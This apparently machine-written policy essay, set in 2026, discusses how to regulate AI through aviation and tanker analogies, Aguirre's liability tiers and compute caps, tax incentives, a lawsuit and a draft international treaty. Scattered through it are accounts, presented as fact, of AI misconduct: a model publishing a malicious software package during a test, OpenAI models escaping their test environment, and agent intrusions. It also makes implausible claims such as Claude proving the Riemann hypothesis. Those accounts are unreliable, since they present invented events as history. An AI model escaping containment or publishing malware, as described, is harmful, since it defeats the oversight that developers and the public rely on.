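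In both cases a sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high. A program called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. Boeing had not classed an MCAS malfunction as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. During development, Boeing also changed MCAS so that it could move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and key FAA engineers did not know about the change.

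The flight-control code on the 737 MAX did what Boeing had specified, so a proof that it met the specification would not have prevented the crashes. The mistakes were in the specification and in the assumptions about the pilots. DO-178C also depends on such assumptions, because a program's assurance level depends on how serious the manufacturer and regulator think a failure would be.

Boeing was under pressure from its main competitor, Airbus, which was already selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if such training became necessary. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

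China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, the European Union followed a day later, and the FAA did so the day after that. The FAA did not let the aircraft return to service for 20 months. Closing airspace to the aircraft was thus a powerful sanction, but regulators had relied on Boeing's assessment until people had died in crashes.

An AI regulator would probably have to delegate some work as well, since developers know their models best. After the 737 MAX crashes, it would be unwise to let a developer decide alone how dangerous a failure could be. Developers would also need to tell the regulator about every important change they make to a model after it is tested. That is harder for AI than for aircraft because developers release new versions every few months.

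### Where the comparison with AI holds

Proposals for safe AI often refer to these industries. ARIA, for instance, wanted its gatekeepers to offer quantitative guarantees like those expected in nuclear power and passenger aviation. Anthony Aguirre, whose licensing tiers for AI are discussed with the law in the next section, also uses these industries as models. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), an earlier edition of the 2026 research agenda, notes that Boeing and Airbus work together on safety information and standards even though they compete.

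Two aircraft manufacturers share safety information with each other, and AI developers could do the same with information that gives nobody much of an advantage, such as a warning about a new way to misuse models. An uncompetitive design is different because the developer that adopts it loses sales. The same two manufacturers competed over how much training pilots would need.

Aviation is a weaker model for quantitative guarantees than it may seem. Engineers must show that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system is extremely improbable, which usually means less than once in a billion flight hours. But DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets no such number. It requires careful work, and regulators trust the result partly because certified software has a good record.

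The calculations work best for physical parts with known failure rates. If each of two pumps fails on one day in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on the same day only once in a million days. Two copies of an AI model would often make the same mistake, so using one to check the other adds much less protection.

Shipbuilders knew how to make a safer tanker before the Exxon Valdez disaster. The oil company ARCO had launched two with double bottoms ten years earlier, in 1979. AI developers know how to build oracles and tools, but not a general-purpose AI with mathematical safety guarantees. Even for oracles and tools, nobody can calculate the reduction in risk as engineers can for a hull. A rule for AI would therefore be more likely to have gaps like the one for undivided cargo tanks. For example, a company could meet a requirement for human approval by paying someone to approve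 everything an AI suggests.

Double hulls also added little cost, making oil at most about 1 percent more expensive, because a double-hull tanker does the same job as a single-hull one. A tool AI, however, can't do everything an agent can. At the median growth rates in Sytsma's simulations, the economy with agents was about 1.7 times as large as the one with tools after 20 years. The tanker case is therefore good evidence that states will accept a small cost if their competitors bear it too, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a tool-only law.

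The time needed for certification would be a bigger problem than the money. A leading AI developer could easily afford $25 million, but ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026. A system that had to wait five years for certification would compete with much more capable ones.

Inspectors can see whether a ship has a second hull, and the owner can't remove it after the inspection, but a customer can turn an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, into an agent with a short program. Engineers can trace aircraft code back to written requirements, but they can't do this with the billions of numbers inside a language model. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, would be easier to apply to a gatekeeper or a simple backup controller than to the AI it supervises. Data centres and test environments are also physical or well-defined enough for inspectors to examine.

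Ports made the tanker rule easy to enforce, since most ships that could pollute US harbours had to enter them. Port authorities in Europe, the Americas and Australia carried out more than 40,000 inspections in 1994. The United States could protect its own coast by turning single-hull tankers away, even while other countries still used them. A country that bans AI agents can stop companies from selling them to its citizens, but agents abroad could still attack its computers. A model that anyone can download does not have to pass through a checkpoint like a port. National action would therefore protect a country less than it did in shipping, although a large market could still influence what foreign developers build.

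Finally, the tanker law followed a disaster that everyone could see, and its location mattered more than its size. The Exxon Valdez spill ranks 36th on ITOPF's list of the largest tanker spills. The Amoco Cadiz spilled six times as much oil off France in 1978, and no double-hull rule followed. But the Exxon Valdez polluted the coast of the United States, which could close its ports to a large part of the world's oil trade. The AI incidents of 2026 also affected organisations in the United States, where several leading developers are based, but the damage was small. Anthropic responded by isolating its tests and continued to sell agents.

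Shipping regulators could correct their rules after the next accident, as they did after the Erika sank, but the first AI disaster large enough to change the law might be too large to recover from.

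## A law that favours tool-only AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to restrict dangerous AI before a disaster forces them to. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposed a law that would regulate tools fairly lightly, make the most capable agents expensive to insure and hard to license, and ban any system that used too much computation. The law would not require developers to build tools, but tools would often be more profitable.

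### Three properties that are dangerous together

Aguirre describes AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has high autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks without much human oversight. It has high generality if it can do many kinds of tasks, including ones its developers did not train it for. It has high intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, at a broad range of tasks.

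The worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, but does nothing else. A self-driving car acts by itself, but only on the road. A general model that only answers questions needs a person to act on the answers. A system with none of these limits could replace humans altogether, and Aguirre expects people would eventually lose control of it.

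This law would permit more than a ban on all agents would. A trading program could still buy shares by itself because it is narrow, and an assistant of modest ability could still book appointments. The economy would therefore lose less than in the RAND comparison, where the tool economy had no agents. In *Engineering the future*, the essay's chapter on tool AI, Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without the most powerful systems, but thinks people would lose surprisingly little. People could also build such systems later, once someone knew how to make them safe.

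When the essay appeared in March 2025, Aguirre knew of no system fully in the danger zone. The best agents of late 2026 may already meet the definitions, at least for software and mathematics. A law passed now might therefore take an existing product away from its customers, who would have more reason to oppose it than if it only prevented a future one.

### Liability and safe harbours

In the United States, a developer normally has to pay for harm only if it was at fault. Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm caused by systems in the danger zone, so they would have to pay however careful they had been. Courts already apply this rule to harm caused by explosives and wild animals.

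For example, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during a test. Under a fault-based rule, the owner of an affected system would have to show that Anthropic or its testing partner had been careless, whereas under strict liability the owner would only have to show that the package had caused damage.

Liability would also be joint and several, which means victims could collect the full amount from any responsible company. Suppose a start-up turns a large developer's model into an agent that causes $100 million in damage, and the start-up can pay only $2 million. The victims could collect the other $98 million from the developer. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

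A safe harbour is a rule that spares a developer this heavier liability if its system meets certain conditions. Aguirre proposes one for each of these kinds of system:

- Small systems use less computation than a set threshold, which must be at least ten times lower than the compute caps described below.
- Weak systems perform below the level of human experts at their intended tasks.
- Narrow systems have a fixed and quite limited range of tasks.
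- Passive systems can do very little without direct human control, even after modest modification.
- Guaranteed systems come with a proof of safety or a risk analysis that shows negligible expected harm.

Oracles and tools could qualify as passive, and AI with mathematical safety guarantees would qualify under the last rule. The developer would have to document an argument that the system meets the conditions, called a safety case, and get a regulator or an accredited auditor to approve it. For a small system, credible estimates of the computation would be enough.

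A made-up example shows when strict liability would change a developer's choice. A passive system would earn $10 billion a year and an agent $15 billion, but the agent has a 5 percent chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage. Strict liability adds an expected $10 billion a year to the agent's costs, so the passive system is more profitable. If the chance is only 1 percent, the expected cost is $2 billion and the developer builds the agent.

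As with oil spills, liability works only if the company can pay for the damage. If the same developer would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, a 5 percent risk costs it only $2.5 billion a year on average, and the agent is again more profitable. Aguirre agrees that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large disasters. Its advantage is speed, since a legislature could clarify who is liable before regulators had written detailed safety standards.

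### Licences for different levels of risk

Licences would follow once those standards existed. The requirements depend on how many of the three properties a system has:

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
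| 3 | Strong in all three | An approved safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and safeguards such as an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

AlphaFold would be in tier 1. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a chatbot, would probably be in tier 2, because it is general and matches experts in some fields but acts only when prompted. If a company connected o3 to other software and let it work unsupervised, the resulting system could be in tier 3, even though the model had not changed.

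Tier 2 would require some money and time from developers of capable tools, but tier 3 would require far more. Like the law Tegmark proposed, tier 3 would effectively ban general-purpose agents until someone could guarantee a limit on their risk.

### Compute caps

A compute cap limits the computation used to train or run an AI system. Computation is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. Aguirre proposes capping the total computation behind an AI's output, including its training, at 10^27 FLOP, and its running speed at 10^20 FLOP per second.

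Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP per second with about 1,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. The speed cap is 100 times higher, or about 100,000 H100s. Aguirre's figures imply that about 10,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also reach it, at a cost of roughly $500 million. A system running at the speed cap would reach the cap on total computation in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

How much an AI could do under the cap depends on how it works. Aguirre roughly estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person, so the cap would let it run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. But o3 used so much computation on a set of visual puzzles that it would have needed about 10^20 FLOP per second to keep up with a person.

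A regulator would also have to decide what counts as one system. Aguirre would include every computation that could have changed an output. Thousands of copies of a model that answer separate customers would then be separate systems, while copies that read each other's work would be one system. This rule is sensible, but to apply it an inspector would have to trace how the copies exchange information.

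A model's total computation is easier to check than its autonomy or intelligence. Very large calculations need specialised chips, which only a few companies make. Developers would have to report any model that uses more than 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP per second, and chipmakers could design large clusters to stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed their permission. Rival countries would need an agreement to enforce the caps on computation on each other.

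### Would the caps make safer designs practical?

Developers can often make an AI more capable by training one large network with more computation, without understanding how it works. Aguirre prefers systems that combine several simpler models with ordinary software, so that people can follow each step. In a hospital, for instance, one model could examine a scan, an ordinary program could check for dangerous drug combinations, and a language model could summarise the results for a doctor.

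Such a system may take more engineering work than a single large network. Aguirre argues that limits on computation would make this safer and more transparent approach the more practical choice, because developers could no longer gain an advantage just by training a larger network. These limits would reduce the alignment tax by constraining the unrestricted design.

This works only if the cap is low enough to constrain developers. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text, as the forum user backslashN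 noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

Aguirre's cap is ten times higher, so it would not have stopped Anthropic from training these models or given it a reason to build them differently. Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers improve a large network without using more computation.

The cap could still affect the largest new models. Commenting on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out the strongest Claude models having used more. He guessed that Anthropic's next large model would use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would exceed the cap. But Aguirre cites research on image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^26 in two and a half years.

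A more serious problem is that the safe harbour for small systems could have a threshold as high as 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the cap. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 could then count as small and escape strict liability, however autonomous they were, if they also ran slowly enough. Aguirre's method of counting compute might give higher totals than Anthropic's, because it includes the training of any other model that wrote training data. Even so, a law with this threshold would probably exempt many of the agents it was meant to discourage.

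Anthropic now favours a lower training-compute threshold for regulation. When it supported SB 53, a California bill on AI safety, it called 10^26 FLOP a starting point, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for models from large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

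If the safe harbour used this lower threshold, it would exclude even GPT-4, which Aguirre estimates took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would close the gap for now, but regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved. Each reduction would affect more companies, including some whose systems posed little risk. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do as well as how much computation they used.

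Kaplan also warned that limiting only the first stage of training could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Aguirre's cap avoids this problem because it covers computation from every stage.

### Whom the law should bind

The safe harbour for passive systems could also cover agents, because a customer can turn an oracle into an agent with a short program. Aguirre acknowledges that added software can do this to language models, and therefore requires a system to remain passive even after modest modification.

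The law's effect depends on what "modest" means. If writing a short program counts as modest, almost no capable general model would qualify as passive, and the law would restrict chatbots as well as agents. If it doesn't, developers could sell almost any chatbot as passive and leave customers to build the agents.

Aguirre suggests training models that are bad at planning, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Both would be harder to turn into agents, but also less useful as tools. A manager who wants help with a construction schedule, for example, needs a model that can plan.

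Another option is to regulate the customer who builds the agent. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a similar choice mathematically in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, a developer makes a general-purpose AI with a certain level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer, and the two share the revenue.

In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, the results are:

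| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 from the developer, 1.00 from the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The second rule backfires, making the product slightly less safe than it would be without the rule. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell anything, so it stops spending on safety and leaves all the safety work to the specialist. The specialist complies because it still makes a tiny profit. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in this simple version, some weak rule for specialists backfires whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. A rule that requires more safety than the companies would provide anyway cannot backfire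 in this way.

With the third rule, the product is twice as safe and both companies earn more. Each can rely on the other because the law binds them both. A promise would not be enough. Once the developer had added 0.50, the specialist would maximise its profit by adding only 0.25, which would raise that profit to 0.313 and reduce the developer's to 0.125. The developer would foresee this and invest less from the start.

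The backfiring effect also appeared when Laufer and colleagues simulated companies that invest in performance as well as safety. But the model assumes that customers pay for safety, so it is weak evidence about a restriction that drives customers away. It also assumes that a specialist can only add safety, whereas a customer who turns a passive model into an agent removes it.

This second difference gives lawmakers another reason to impose duties on both companies. If only the developer had duties, its customers could undo the restriction, and if only the customers had them, the developer would have no reason to make its model hard to convert. Joint and several liability gives each a reason to care what the other does. A developer might monitor how customers use its model, or refuse to sell to a start-up that could not pay for an accident.

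None of this is possible once anyone can download a model and run it privately. Aguirre would give such models no exemption, and regulators would have to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. A capable general model released for download could therefore hardly qualify as passive.

### Paying for safety through the tax code

Governments could also reward developers for safer designs instead of making other designs more expensive. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), an article in the SMU Law Review, Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel propose a tax credit for AI safety research and incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. Under their proposal, the government would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects.

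They argue that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. American policymakers hesitate to impose ordinary regulation because they think it would hold back only US companies. Tax incentives could make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable.

That makes the proposal easier to adopt, but limits how much it can help an uncompetitive design. In the earlier example of two developers, a subsidy of more than 50 for each restricted system would change their choice as effectively as a fine of the same size. But the government would have to pay more than 100 in total, whereas with a fine that both developers avoided, it would pay only for inspections. In the version with the heavier tax, the subsidies would have to total more than 180.

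The research credit covers only part of the loss. It can pay engineers to develop a better oracle, but it doesn't replace the sales the developer loses because the oracle can't book a flight. The incentives for customers address those lost sales more directly. If a business earns $1,000 a year more with an agent than with a tool, an incentive of more than $1,000 a year would make the tool more profitable.

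Such payments would have to grow as agents improved. If agents eventually made the economy 1.7 times as large, as in the RAND study's median case, no government could afford to make up the difference. Taking back tax benefits would put some pressure on unsafe developers, but a developer that expected to earn more from agents could repay the money. Tax incentives are therefore better suited to designs with a small alignment tax, such as verified software, than to a general switch from agents to tools. The tax authority would also have to define a safe product, so it would face many of the same problems as a regulator deciding which systems are passive.

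### A lawsuit to stop new models

Aguirre's law would list the situations in which judges could halt AI development that endangered the public. In November 2026, without waiting for such a law, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the nonprofits want a judge to stop these companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

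The nonprofits' case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including developing artificial general intelligence and AI systems that improve themselves. The day after the nonprofits sued, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July and quotes AI companies' own warnings. For example, Anthropic stated in documents for its planned share sale that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. That warning supports Aguirre's view that liability alone is not enough.

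The order the nonprofits want would be much less selective than Aguirre's law. It would cover new models, whether tools or agents, so it would give no advantage to a company that chose the safer design. It would bind five leading rivals at once, so none would lose customers to a newer model from the other four. But developers outside the case, including those in China, could continue and eventually overtake them.

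On the day of the lawsuit, Swenson reported that Congress had not yet regulated AI, so the United States had no federal law like the one Aguirre proposed. But Democrats had just won control of Congress and were stressing the need for regulation. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. If a US law introduced in January 2027 took as long, it would take effect in mid-2030. By then, at the rate of progress Aguirre cites, a model that now needs 10^27 FLOP would need about 4 × 10^25, far below the cap.

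## Agreements between states to forbid the unrestricted design

A national law binds only companies within that country's jurisdiction. If the United States alone banned the most capable agents, foreign developers would gain the customers that American companies lost, and perhaps their investors and engineers too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too but the two countries did nothing to restrain developers elsewhere, one of those developers would probably catch up in a couple of years.

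Scher and colleagues at MIRI fear that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction no matter which country built it. They therefore drafted a worldwide ban that might last for decades. They offer the draft as an example for governments to adapt and acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet.

The US and China would lead the agreement because most of the top AI developers are there. Each would have a veto on the council that governs the agreement. A technical body would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits as AI changed. In an emergency, its director could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

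### Limits on training

Nobody can reliably predict what an AI will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits computation instead:

| Computation used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve the training | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with a few exceptions | More than two years |

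For training runs in the middle range, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the data centre and give written approval. The developer would have to show them its code and data and use only training methods from an approved list. The technical body could stop the training if the model developed worrying abilities.

Models that already exist get a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training. Without it, a developer could take a large model from before the agreement and keep making it more capable.

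These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the maximum. Aguirre's proposed cap is 1,000 times the maximum. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous, and because algorithms would improve before the agreement took effect. States have accepted limits below what they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the US and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

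### Finding the chips

Within 120 days, each country would have to bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this would affect hardly any private individuals. Companies would still own their chips and could use them remotely.

Inspectors could track new chips from the factory, because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Taiwan could take part without signing the agreement, as it does with nuclear inspections.

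Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one. With current methods, chips exchange much more data when training a model than when running one. Slow network cables would therefore let a data centre serve customers but prevent it from training a large model. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared calculations to check the results. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

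None of these checks would show whether customers use a model as a tool or as an agent. A data centre could pass all of them while running millions of existing agents. The draft is easier to enforce than a tool-only law partly because it doesn't regulate how people use the models they already have.

### Secret projects

The most obvious objection is that a country could hide some of its chips. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to conceal because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

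At the assumed speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in 12 days. They would reach 10^25 in about four months and 10^26 in a little over three years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a secret project with equally good algorithms might train quite capable models in an undetected data centre.

Scher and colleagues reply that chips are not the only evidence of a secret project. Such a project also needs skilled people, some of whom may be frightened by what they are building. The draft agreement would offer whistleblowers and their families protection and asylum abroad. Members could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision.

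But the council can order such an inspection only if all its members agree. The US and China could therefore each block an inspection of their own sites. Checks on military data centres might also be less intrusive, to protect their secrets. The two countries would have to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, which the draft expects them to use.

### Limits on research

Better algorithms could make the limits on training ineffective, even if no one hides any chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, reduced the computation needed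 by a factor of about seven.

If regulators kept lowering the limits, they would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft therefore restricts the research itself. Governments would control or prohibit work on more capable general-purpose AI, cheaper ways to train it, training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, would remain legal.

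Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. This may be feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, and perhaps a few hundred of them are essential. There is also a precedent for giving such people other work. From 1994, an international centre employed former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful research so that they would not help other countries build weapons.

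Keeping track of people is less effective if AI can do the research. Since Scher and colleagues published their draft, Alpöge has used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a model that can help with this may also find better training methods. A small team could then make progress with a model that the agreement lets it run. Scher and colleagues had already warned that once AI can do much of AI research, governments must control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which requires more invasive monitoring. An agreement signed now might already need such controls.

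### Enforcement

Countries outside the agreement would find it hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, which would give them a reason to join. Members that broke the rules could face sanctions or lose their chips. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large groups of chips.

The draft allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb a facility if they have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence there. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

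This threat might deter a small country, but it is much less believable against the US or China, because both have nuclear weapons. Even weaker countries sometimes defy a treaty and accept the consequences, as North Korea did when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and developed nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues point out that one such failure would be far more serious with superintelligence than with nuclear weapons.

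### Why a ban does not produce a safer design

A ban removes the competitor that makes a safe design unprofitable. Suppose a company could earn $15 billion a year from a new unrestricted agent. A new system behind a gatekeeper would bring in $10 billion, minus the cost of the models, specifications and proofs. The company could also keep selling its old models and earn $4 billion. (These figures are invented.)

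Without a ban, the company builds the agent even if the proofs cost nothing, because the agent earns $15 billion and the gatekeeper earns $10 billion. With a ban on new agents, the gatekeeper only has to earn more than the old models. If the proofs and other safety work cost $5 billion, the gatekeeper earns $5 billion and the company builds it. If they cost $7 billion, the gatekeeper earns only $3 billion, so the company keeps selling its old models instead.

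The draft agreement could also prohibit the gatekeeper's AI. A new general-purpose oracle trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, like an agent of the same size, unless the technical body made an exception. A new training method that made models safer would have to be on the approved list before anyone could use it above 10^22 FLOP, while existing agents could stay on the market.

Scher and colleagues want researchers to use the time during the ban to learn how to make superintelligence safe. They suggest that governments might lift the ban after researchers had spent years solving alignment problems and agreed that their methods worked. But a company that solved such a problem might have to wait decades to sell the result, so governments would probably have to pay for much of the research.

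### Licences and conditional bans

Two other plans would give more developers a way to continue. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and colleagues, begins with national laws meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then adds international institutions to keep those laws in place. National regulators would license developers, restrict AI that improves itself and require a safety case before release. Miotti had earlier proposed a more centralised system, with a single multinational consortium developing all models above 10^24 FLOP. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reject exemptions for an international laboratory. Their conditional AI safety treaty would let companies train models above a threshold as long as government AI safety institutes were convinced the risk was acceptable. Otherwise, the developer's home country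 would have to pause the work.

The conditional treaty would give developers the strongest incentive to adopt a safer design. A developer with such a design could include a mathematical proof in its safety case, and might be allowed to continue while a rival with an unrestricted agent had to stop. This works only if the institutes can tell the two designs apart. According to the UK's AISI, current tests cannot certify that a system is safe. If the institutes approved unrestricted agents as well, developers would have no reason to choose the safer design.

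Licensing also depends on regulators who can refuse powerful companies. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how Chinese regulation works in practice, questions the plan's assumption that national regulators would be independent enough from politics. A lack of independence would be a problem for any treaty that leaves enforcement to its members, because a government that wanted its own developers to win could sign and then license everything they built.

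Trade could give governments a reason to enforce the rules. In another proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review, an international organisation would certify countries that meet common standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This resembles the US tanker law, which worked because shipowners needed access to American ports. Research on past treaties also suggests that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include a means of enforcement.

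### Lost benefits

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and end the American lead. Unlike a tool-only law, it would prohibit large new tools as well as large new agents, but would let companies keep using the agents they have.

The length of the ban matters a great deal, because most of the gains from agents in Sytsma's simulations came late. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't know whether it would be enough. They prefer an agreement that permits a long halt and lets governments end it early.

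Supporters of these agreements mainly argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, since governments regulate nuclear power to prevent much smaller risks. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers who answered thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey shows that the worry is common among experts, but most respondents gave a lower figure, and nobody can measure the true probability.

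In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Whether governments act on this depends on how likely and how bad they think that catastrophe would be. In Dalrymple's model of gatekeepers, a player who put the risk at 10 percent would gain by breaking the agreement, but the model counts a catastrophe only as gaining nothing from AI and leaves out the loss of everything people already have. A government that counted that loss could reasonably keep the agreement at the same 10 percent risk. A government that thought the danger was exaggerated would mainly see the advantage of getting ahead.

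### Concentrated power

The agreement would also give governments new powers to monitor data centres and researchers, which they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that having no agreement would be worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest limiting the new powers to narrow purposes and making their use transparent.

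This is a reasonable answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less convincing to countries that would have little say in the agreement. A French company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors. France could suggest changes to the rules, but the council would not have to adopt them. The draft allows more countries to join the council, although each new member with a veto would slow its decisions.

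### What governments did in 2026

MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) describes how countries might reach such an agreement gradually. The US and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and would start tracking their chips. They would then tell each other about major training runs in advance, and only later negotiate limits that inspectors could verify.

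The US government soon showed that it could restrict a developer on its own territory quickly and without a treaty. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Both were available again on 1 July. The action targeted those two models, not agents in general, and did not bind developers in other countries. In September, President Trump and several technology executives agreed on a plan that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

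The European Union can regulate foreign developers that sell in its market. Since 2 August, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to restrict the sale of general-purpose models in the EU and to fine their providers. The Act classes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, whether they only answer questions or act by themselves. It does not require developers to choose one design over the other.

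The Commission's powers may also start too late. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the testing of unreleased models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission could keep a dangerous agent away from European customers but could not make its developer isolate it during tests. The intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July all happened during tests.

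International declarations have called for less than a ban on the unrestricted design. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that on 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. France did not sign the call. Human oversight could mean tool AI, but it could also mean that someone watches an agent and can interrupt it.

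In November, France led its own initiative, the Paris Call. The Dutch government published the text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which acknowledges that no country or company can manage the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but that the US, China, Google and Meta did not. The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak.

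The signatories promised mechanisms for shutting models down, which is the closest any of these measures comes to a design requirement. But the promise still allows agents, and an agent with an off-switch can do nearly everything an unrestricted system can. Developers therefore give up little by keeping the promise, and oracles and tools gain no advantage from it.

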